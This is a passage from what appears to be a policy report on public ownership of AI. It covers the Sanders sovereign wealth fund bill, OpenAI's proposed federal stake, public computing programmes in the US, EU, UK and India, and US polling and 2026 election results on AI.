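| Company dividends only, at 1.2% of $7 trillion | $84 billion | $247 |

AI shares could well fall by a quarter. Investors sold them heavily in the autumn of 2026, worried about how companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. An index of chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Sanders fund would hold only AI businesses, so no other investments would cushion such a drop. People who had come to rely on its payments would receive less, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares and Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses.

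Sanders told Roll Call that the cash for the payout would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. The last row of the table assumes that the companies pay about as much in dividends, relative to their value, as large American companies have in recent years.

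The bill provides only that no payout may require the fund to sell shares, although Roll Call describes it as banning sales. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* suggests that the shares could support government borrowing or that the fund could earn money from derivatives, which are contracts based on the shares' prices. Both could raise cash before the companies make profits, but borrowing adds to public debt, and derivatives require the fund to give up some future gains or take on more risk.

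The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money and decide how to divide it, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a direct payment.

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's tracking page (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

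### OpenAI's fund, capital accounts and federal stakes

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund, and describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

A more specific version emerged in July 2026. OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. That is $125 per American, and paying out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration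 as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very early stage. In October the idea was still only circulating among politicians and think tanks.

*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may also want something in return: insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. The public would be providing that insurance for only $6 a person.

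Universal capital accounts would give people their own investments instead of a claim on a common fund. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presents them as one option if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, alongside a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends starting sooner, by making more people eligible for existing capital accounts at around 5 percent unemployment, and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies.

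The nearest existing model is Trump Accounts, which opened for contributions in July 2026. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add money. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) explains that contributions are generally limited to $5,000 a year and that the accounts may hold only broad funds of American shares. Such funds already include listed AI companies, but not those that have not yet sold shares to the public.

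Greg Leiserson, an economist who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, objects in Fortune's *Trump accounts for kids get funding boost from Dalio and BlackRock* (2025) that tax-favoured accounts mainly help families with money to spare. At a return of 5 percent a year, the government's $1,000 alone grows to about $2,400 after 18 years. If the family also adds $5,000 a year, the account reaches about $143,000. Equal deposits from the government would avoid that gap, and the rules let public bodies contribute for whole groups of children beyond the annual limit. Carla would still get nothing, because the accounts are for children.

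The Trump administration has already bought into individual companies. It converted grants for the chip maker Intel into a 10 percent stake, which by July 2026 was worth five times what the government had paid (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*). Since the Intel deal, it has announced deals with more than two dozen companies. In June 2026 President Trump said he would soon meet AI companies to discuss public stakes in them. He ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but only Congress can create one, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

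| Plan | Public stake | Who votes the shares | What the public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of covered AI businesses | Federal commission | Nothing |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% of each leading developer | Undecided | Nothing in cash |
| Trump Accounts | Index funds owned by individual children | Fund managers | $1,000 for each eligible child, plus tax breaks |
| Intel deal | 10% of one company | Government, usually in line with Intel's board | Grants it had already promised or paid |

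### Oil funds in Alaska and Norway

Supporters of public shares often cite Alaska, which has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. Alaska's fund is worth more than $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

Alaska's dividend has not caused people to stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible explanation is that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs in shops and other local businesses. The result is a good guide to the effects of paying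 $1,000 or $2,000 a year, but not to those of a dividend large enough to replace a salary.

Alaska also shows how politics can change a dividend. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Payments fell by more than two-thirds without a matching fall in the fund's value, because legislators decide how much of the annual withdrawal to pay out and now spend most of it on state services. Congress would face the same choice every year under the Sanders bill.

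Alaska bases its withdrawals on the fund's average value over five years, which makes them much steadier than its dividends. If share prices fell by a quarter and stayed there, the withdrawal would drop by about 5 percent in the first year the average included the fall. Sanders would average over only one year, so the whole fall could reach households within about a year.

Norway puts the state's oil and gas income into a fund worth about $2 trillion and spends roughly 3 percent of the fund a year through the national budget, rather than paying dividends to individuals. The fund may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company, except in property companies. It invests only abroad and holds mostly small stakes in thousands of companies. This diversifies Norway's wealth beyond oil, whereas a fund made up entirely of AI shares would tie public income to one industry.

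DeHaven argues that Alaska and Norway saved money from oil that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas private investors own AI companies. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained it on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That argument supports some payment for the use of people's work, but it does not explain why the payment should be half of every covered company, including a chip maker that never trained a model on anyone's writing.

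Oil also stays in the ground while a government and a company argue over terms, but much of an AI company's value depends on what its investors and engineers do next, and they can go elsewhere.

### Would public shares reduce investment?

Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the Sanders bill the most potentially destructive technology legislation ever proposed. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), they argue that it would deter innovation and let China take the lead in AI. They also argue that separating AI businesses would end the internal subsidies that companies such as Google use to pay for computing, and would be hard to carry out where AI is part of almost every service. They expect the bill to reach well beyond AI developers, to companies such as Dell, Tesla and Nvidia.

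They misread the bill when they object that it taxes gross receipts and would therefore leave unprofitable developers with less money to reinvest. Gross receipts determine only which companies the tax covers. Those companies pay in shares, so they lose no cash.

The rule for later share issues supports their conclusion better. Suppose a developer is worth 200 after the tax and wants to raise 10 from new investors for a project. It has to give the fund as many new shares as it sells, so the public gets half of the project without paying for any of it. If the project turns out to be worth 15, the new investors get their 10 back, the fund gains 7.5 and the earlier private shareholders lose 2.5. Those shareholders lose money unless the project is worth at least 20, twice what it cost. The company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but young AI companies depend heavily on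 selling shares.

Congress could fix much of this by exempting new shares that investors buy at a fair price. The public's percentage would then shrink as the company grew, but there would no longer be a 50 percent charge on new investment.

Investors in other industries might also worry that they would be next. Suppose a start-up costs 10 to build and has an expected value of 12. If investors see more than a one-in-three chance that the government will take half, the expected value to them drops below 10 and they won't invest. AI start-ups would know the rule in advance. They would owe nothing if their annual AI receipts were $199 million, but half their shares if receipts were $201 million, so they would have a strong reason to stay just under the limit.

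### Taxes and takings

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Critics say the Sanders bill would do that. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) describes the share transfer as "seizing property" (the payment would be yearly, not monthly as the title says). Supporters can reply that Congress has wide powers to tax and that American courts rarely treat a tax as a taking.

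Payment in shares weakens that defence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it. In one year, the growers had to set aside 47 percent. The decision concerned crops taken under a farm programme, not shares taken as a tax, but a court might treat a demand for shares as a similar demand for property in kind.

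The Constitution also requires Congress to divide direct taxes, such as a tax on owning land, among the states by population. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, which would exempt it from that requirement if the courts accept the label. They may reject it, so the legal risk is serious.

Ordinary savers also own some of the shares through pension funds and retirement accounts, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks whether diluting those holdings would take from the people the bill is supposed to help. Some would lose, but most would gain if the shares kept their value and everyone received an equal part of the fund. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per person. Anyone who held less than twice that amount, about $41,000, in covered shares before the tax would gain more from the fund than they lost. Most Americans own far less, because the richest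 tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

### Can a government own what it regulates?

DeHaven warns that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, since it also buys from them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Axios makes the same point about the proposed government stake in OpenAI, because federal officials may have to decide whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. Officials already make similar decisions. In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had imposed on Anthropic's latest models. If the government had owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, Anthropic could reasonably have asked whether the controls were meant to help its rival.

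The government already has an interest in corporate profits because it taxes them at 21 percent. But that interest is much the same whichever company makes the profit, whereas a stake in one company gives officials a reason to favour it. Equal stakes in all the main developers would remove that bias but create one against price competition. If OpenAI wins a customer from Anthropic by cutting its price, a fund that owns half of each company earns less overall. The title of the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* reflects this fear. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate competitors' behaviour, but if two companies with the same half-owner both chose not to cut prices, it would be hard to tell why.

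Owning even small stakes in companies can push a government to compromise its principles. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the country's sovereign wealth fund excludes companies. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, on which much of its return depended.

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker support public ownership and think critics of Trump's deals overlook how it can help democracy. They want the public to have a say in how a few AI companies change work and public debate, and they fault the Trump administration for making its deals with little public discussion. They cite Volkswagen as one of many European companies with a public shareholder. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes, enough to block major decisions. When Volkswagen planned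 deep cuts in 2024, the state's votes strengthened the workers' position, as did the workers' seats on the board and their powerful union. The company and the union still agreed to shed more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030, without compulsory redundancies.

A veto by the Sanders commission would cost each citizen little. Suppose it blocked a product that would have added $100 billion to a company's value. The fund would lose half of that, and a 5 percent payout would shrink by about $7 per person a year. Because the loss is so small, citizens could afford to put safety before profit, but few voters would notice if the commission blocked a useful product for poor reasons. Private shareholders would lose the other $50 billion.

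### Buying shares instead of taking them

A government that wants only a share of the returns can avoid most of these problems. It can hold non-voting shares, or let an independent manager vote them under fixed rules, so that politicians do not run the companies. It can buy a broad index fund, which holds shares in nearly every listed company, so that it does not favour one AI developer over another. It can also pay the market price, which removes the objection that it is taking property and gives investors little reason to fear that it will take their next project.

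Broad holdings are also better at capturing the gains from automation. If competing vendors charge Ana only what it costs to run their AI systems, her insurance company keeps the saving, at least until its own rivals cut their prices. A fund that held only the vendors' shares would get none of that saving, but an index fund could get some of it because it also owns shares in listed insurers.

The public gains much less if the government pays full price for its shares. Suppose the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent interest and the shares returned 7 percent a year. The public would earn $30 billion a year after interest, or about $88 per person. If share prices fell by a quarter, it would lose $250 billion before interest, or about $735 per person. The return above the interest rate compensates the public for taking that risk.

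The purchase would still partly insure people who live on their wages. If AI moves far more income to capital than investors now expect, share prices will rise just as wages come under pressure, and the fund will have more to pay out. But the government has to buy before investors expect this change, because once they do, share prices will already include much of the gain.

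## Publicly owned computing power

A public fund can hold shares in AI companies and still leave every decision about the technology to those companies. Some advocates of public control would rather have the government own or rent chips, so that it can decide which models to train and who may use them.

Kasy wants the public to share control of the resources that AI requires. Computing power is easier to control than data or expertise because a chip sits in a known building, draws a measurable amount of electricity and does one job at a time, while anyone can copy a dataset and an engineer can resign. Chips are also expensive, and few companies own many of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to California Compute, which campaigns for a public alternative. Whoever allocates the chips therefore influences which AI gets built, though employers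 still decide how to use it.

### Owning, renting, regulating or funding a model

A government can own AI computers itself. The University of Bristol runs Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. By 2030, the government will have spent about £350 million on Isambard-AI and a smaller machine in Cambridge, according to the official guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Taxpayers bear the loss if the chips go unused or become outdated.

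When a government rents private capacity and passes it on to users, as India does, more of that risk stays with the owner, but the government has less say over the building and its other customers.

Regulating computing power as a utility would leave data centres in private hands but require their owners to serve every customer on equal, published terms. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose such rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A cloud company that also sells AI has a reason to overcharge rival developers or turn them away, and these rules would stop it from doing so.

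Setting prices would be harder. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $40,000, and the chip runs 8,000 hours a year for four years. That cost comes to $1.25 an hour. Add $0.50 for electricity and staff, and $0.25 for a 10 percent return on the average $20,000 still invested, and a fair price is $2 an hour. If better chips make this one worthless after two years, the fair price is $3.25. Regulators can set prices for power lines because the lines last for decades, but they would have to guess how long a chip will be useful.

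A government can also pay for a model. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, and anyone can download the model and inspect how they trained it. India instead pays private start-ups to build models, so the public funds models it does not own.

### How a researcher gets time on the machines

The American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, pays universities to buy and run supercomputers. NAIRR combines time on some of them with computing capacity from other agencies and from companies.

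University researchers, teachers, public agencies and small firms with federal grants can apply for free computing time through the NAIRR pilot. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Applicants explain the project and how many hours of computing it needs in under three pages. At least two reviewers assess each proposal. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies computing power then matches the successful proposals to machines. Applicants hear within three months, and those who succeed have a year to use the time and must make their results public. Companies that lend computing power normally see the proposals, but applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep theirs hidden.

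Reviewers judge whether a project is feasible, is ready to start and needs the machines. None of the criteria covers how the project will affect workers or who will earn money from the result.

### Public programmes in December 2026

The table uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as a common yardstick where possible.

| Programme | Capacity | Public money | Users and charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
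| NAIRR (US) | 1,360 H100-class chips at federally funded sites, plus older chips and company donations | $35 million over five years for coordination; machines funded separately | About 900 teams so far; free | Pilot becoming a long-term programme |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Undecided | None yet | Plan due 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 H100 equivalents at the largest | About €10 billion for 2021–27, including other supercomputers | Free for small AI firms; other businesses can pay | 19 selected, opening gradually |
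| EU gigafactories | At least 220,000 H100 equivalents at first, 600,000 later | €2 billion at first, perhaps €10 billion in all | None yet | Bidding under way |
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips of various kinds | More than ₹10,000 crore (about $1.1 billion) for the whole mission | 190 projects; about ₹65 (70 US cents) an hour | Operating |

NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (GovExec, 2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run NAIRR's new operations centre, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The $35 million pays for a website, training and user support, but no chips. NAIRR still lacks permanent legal status, and MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to provide it.

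CalCompute has not been built. A 2025 California law calls for a plan to create it as a state-owned cloud, preferably within the University of California, but only if legislators provide the money. The law gives labour and consumer representatives seats on the 14-member group that is to write the plan. The California Legislature specified that the group dissolves once it reports, so its labour and consumer representatives would have no automatic role in deciding who uses the machines.

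The EU's AI factories are supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and businesses. A small AI company can ask for up to 50,000 chip-hours and get an answer within four working days, according to LUMI, the centre in Finland. 50,000 chip-hours is enough to run 100 chips for about three weeks.

Gigafactories would be much larger and mostly private. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), companies would build and run up to seven sites, each costing at least €4–5 billion. The EU and member states would buy computing time in advance at an agreed price, for perhaps five years. The EU's payments may not exceed 17 percent of what a site spends on computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. A public body would have to approve changes of ownership and would monitor who uses the machines. Bidding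 for the three large sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the four medium sites to February 2027 because some governments had not finished budgeting for them.

India asks cloud companies to bid for the right to supply chips. Early bids averaged ₹115.85 an hour, 42 percent below market prices, according to a 2025 ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. The government then pays 40 percent of the cost for most users, and all of it for start-ups training large general-purpose models, as Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* explains.

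### Public and private spending compared

*Fortune* reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. Some of it pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend as much as various public programmes, assuming $1.15 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound.

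| Programme | Amount | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's computing infrastructure office, 2025 financial year | $249 million | 3 hours |
| First phase of the gigafactories, public money only | €2 billion | 27 hours |
| British public computing up to 2030 | Up to £2 billion | 32 hours |
| Genesis Mission, an American programme for AI in science | $5 billion | 2.5 days |
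| Gigafactories, all public and private money | €30 billion | 17 days |

A comparison based on electricity gives a similar result. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts for its computers. An H100 chip and its share of the server use about 1.4 kilowatts, so that much power could run about 675,000 H100s, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. The seven gigafactories together need to reach only 600,000 H100 equivalents, and not for several years. If the public received computing time in proportion to its roughly one-third share of the equipment cost, it would control the equivalent of 200,000 H100s.

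### What public machines can do

This is still plenty for most research. NAIRR's example projects include training a model to detect disease in medical scans and testing existing models for security flaws. A tax office could also run a downloadable model on public machines without sending anyone's records to a vendor.

Training a large model takes far more computing. The bigger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this model. The table compares that with a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a plausible size for a leading model. It assumes that each H100-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that nobody else is using the machine.

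| Machine | H100-class chips | Model the size of Apertus | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 33 days | 17 months |
| JUPITER, the largest EU AI factory machine | 24,000 | 8 days | 4 months |
| Large gigafactory at full size | 100,000 | 2 days | 1 month |

Europe could therefore already carry out one very large training run if every other user of JUPITER gave up their access for four months. Keeping up with the leading developers would take more computing power, because they also need chips for failed experiments and for serving hundreds of millions of users. They will also have advanced further by the time the gigafactories open, in 2028 at the earliest.

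Britain is also trying to reduce how much computing power AI needs. It has given £60 million to two university laboratories (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*). One will develop open models for widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without vast data centres.

### Would different people benefit?

Advocates hope that public computing power will spread AI's benefits beyond the largest companies. In the example of Ana and Carla, a public cloud that let a competitor offer Ana the AI system for 10, instead of the monopoly vendor's 30, would save her 20, some of which might later reach her customers. If the monopoly vendor were foreign, the country as a whole would be 20 richer. Carla would lose her job either way, and more clerks might lose theirs if the system were cheaper, because employers could save money by automating work that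 had been too cheap to replace.

Publicly owned computers could help Carla if their managers favoured tools that make workers more valuable, but that requires a rule for choosing projects. Charis Papaevangelou and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam want access to depend on public-interest goals that public institutions and civic groups help set. In *The AI Gigafactory* (2026), they think the EU's plan does the opposite, making the public "a minority tenant" in infrastructure it helps pay for.

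Almost all the evidence so far is about access. NAIRR counts the teams it has served and India counts the projects it has approved, but neither figure shows whether prices fell, wages rose or new companies took business from established ones. Britain's first evaluation covers only the set-up and early operation of its machines, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). It is a starting point for measuring effects on prices, wages and competition later.

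In *Restructuring Research* (2008), Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb found that BITNET, a network that linked university computers in the 1980s, increased collaboration between engineering researchers, and that middle-ranking universities gained most. Shared computing power may likewise broaden the group of people who do AI research, but whether it changes who earns the income from AI is unknown.

### Ageing chips, poor allocation and American suppliers

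Governments are slow to buy chips, which lose value quickly. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou warn that hardware ordered now for the gigafactories could be out of date before they open. Britain promised in January 2025 to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but its two main machines had the same number of chips in April 2026 as in July 2025, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Renting computing time instead of buying machines avoids part of this problem, and the EU favours bidders who install the latest chips. But a long contract can lock in a high price. If the market price of an hour of computing started at $2 and fell by a quarter each year, a government that paid $2 an hour for five years would spend 64 percent more than one that rented year by year.

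Officials may also give computing time to the wrong people. In India, one start-up, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 of the first 4,423 chips, according to a press report reposted as *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so this is not necessarily favouritism. Dividing Sarvam's chips among 190 projects would have given each about 22, enough for research but not for a national model. A government has to choose between those aims, and a low price makes the choice harder because more people apply.

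Nobody knows how much businesses would pay to use public machines. The experts Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou consulted saw little demand from European industry for gigafactories. Yet when a European programme invited small firms to propose generative AI projects using supercomputers, it reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than a day, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. Both can be true because firms will apply for support that they would not pay for. If demand were low and customers used the $2 chip for only half its hours, its capital cost per useful hour would double from $1.50 to $3.

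Public spending could also crowd out private investment by raising the price of chips. That effect is probably tiny, because the amount equals what four companies spend in 17 days. A greater risk is that governments will help pay for data centres that investors would have built anyway. The public would still get computing time for its money, so it would lose only what it paid above the market price.

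Much of the money will go to American chip makers, even though the programme is meant to make Europe more independent. CDE Almería reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Supporters can answer that control of the data centre still matters, because the owner decides who may use it and which country's law protects the data. The German industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) wants to exclude any bid controlled by a large non-European cloud company. Neither European control of the data centres nor this exclusion would help if the United States restricted chip exports.

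Market-minded critics can also point out that private computing is already cheap. At $2 an hour, the 10,000 chip-hours that Britain offers first-time users would cost $20,000, which a research grant could cover without any public data centre. This argument is strong for small projects but weaker for work on confidential records, or for researchers who want to test a company's models without depending on that company for chips. Companies can also stop donating computing. Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave NAIRR a million H100 hours, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. But in January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

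## How voters, legislatures and citizens' assemblies make these decisions

Officials who allocate public computing time, vote a public fund's shares or collect an AI tax should act for the public. Whether they do depends on people forming an opinion and electing someone who shares it, a legislature passing a law, an agency writing the detailed rules, and somebody enforcing them. A popular idea can fail at any of these steps.

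### What Americans say they want

Americans' views on the speed of AI barely change with how the question is asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 64 percent of adults thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February survey by the Pew Research Center that also offered "not sure" as an answer. Sixteen percent chose it, but 63 percent still said "too quickly". Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI instead of its development, and 6 in 10 said it was moving too fast.

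Opinions of AI in general depend more on which answers a poll offers. When Pew offered a middle option in June, 37 percent took it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited. In an October poll without a middle option, 42 percent said AI was good for society and 57 percent said it was bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Half said it was good for them personally. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five.

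In an experiment reported in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked some people whether they supported a law making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and asked others the same question with Senator Bernie Sanders named as the sponsor. Naming him reduced Republican support from 59 to 48 percent. The table shows the overall results, along with those of a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* and of Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), in which people could choose as many of seven ideas as they liked.

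| Proposal | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Give the public half of AI companies' stock | No sponsor named | 69% |
| | Sanders named | 64% |
| Build a data centre nearby | No cost mentioned | 37% |
| | Energy bill rises by $5 a month | 23% |
| | Energy bill rises by $50 a month | 12% |
| Tax AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | One of seven ideas to tick | 40% |

The dividend was the most popular idea on the list, narrowly ahead of free retraining, and only 9 percent ticked "do nothing". The stock transfer and the dividend are different policies, but people also tend to agree to a proposal more readily when a pollster asks about it directly than when they have to pick it from a list. The stock question also did not mention a cost, such as the effect on retirement accounts, and the data-centre answers suggest that mentioning one could change the responses a great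 deal.

The wording of some poll questions strongly favors one answer. For example, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and encouraging innovation "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Nearly 60 percent chose the workers, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. But politicians can safely ignore a majority's view on an issue that doesn't decide its votes, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in the same research, though it had risen faster than any other.

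People also want the government to act, even though they have little faith that it will do so well. In Verasight's June poll, 49 percent thought the government should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15 percent preferred the companies. But 67 percent told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

### What the 2026 elections decided

Super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $79 million supporting or opposing AI in races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who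 gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the money may have changed who won without changing the winner's views on AI. Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest expenditure on such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed after her opponent nicknamed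 her "Data Center Darline".

Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, but so did many other Republicans. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the publication Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result makes AI legislation more likely, but it does not show whether voters prefer a token tax, wage insurance or a public fund.

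Voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local votes on restricting their construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity costs and local control. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the places that voted were not a random sample. Even if a town keeps out a data centre, its insurance clerks can still lose their jobs to AI software running in another state.

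### From a bill to a working rule

As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have enacted none of the year's main economic bills on AI. Sanders's ownership bill, Representative Greg Casar's AI tax and Senator Ron Wyden's unemployment benefits bill will all lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The new majority could pass a tax through a budget procedure that needs 51 Senate votes instead of the usual 60, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

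A law's effect also depends on the rules that decide which employers it covers. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of the automated tools they use to screen job applicants. The city agency enforcing the law wrote rules that cover only tools whose output outweighs or overrules human judgement. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. An employer that considers its tool a mere aid need not publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is exempt or breaking the law. Casar's tax has a similar weakness, because an employer that runs an open model owes the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

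### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In elections and polls, people give quick answers to questions they may never have studied. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot get evidence and time to discuss it before they make recommendations.

Taiwan's government held an online citizens' assembly in March 2024 on fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who resembled the population in characteristics such as age and sex. They met in small groups and strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. In July the legislature passed a law that requires this and can make platforms liable for victims' losses. The government had a specific problem and already wanted to act, which probably helped the proposal become law.

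Britain's People's Panel on AI was much smaller and less influential. Eleven randomly selected people attended events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They recommended a global body to govern AI, a role for citizens in British decisions, and training to help people through the transition. The nonprofit Connected by Data organised the panel, so the government had no duty to respond.

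Belgium convened 60 people, also chosen by lot, for three weekends in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU governments. Their report was meant to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. But negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, before the panel first met, so the panel could influence only later policy.

None of these panels had binding power, and none had to choose between taxes or decide who should own AI companies. Taiwan's example shows that ordinary people can settle a practical question that a government is ready to act on. It is weaker evidence that an assembly could persuade a legislature to take half of a company's shares. Organisers also have considerable influence because they choose the question and the experts.

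### Why small groups often win

Critics of intervention doubt that collective decisions will be democratic. They draw on public-choice theory, which assumes that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as people in markets do. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain.

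Suppose a tax break gives five AI companies a total of $3.4 billion a year and costs 340 million Americans $10 each. Lobbying that makes the tax break 1 percentage point more likely to survive is worth $6.8 million to each company, while a campaign that makes it 1 point less likely to survive is worth 10 cents to each citizen. Each side has $34 million at stake in total, but a citizen can leave the campaigning to others and still get the same benefit.

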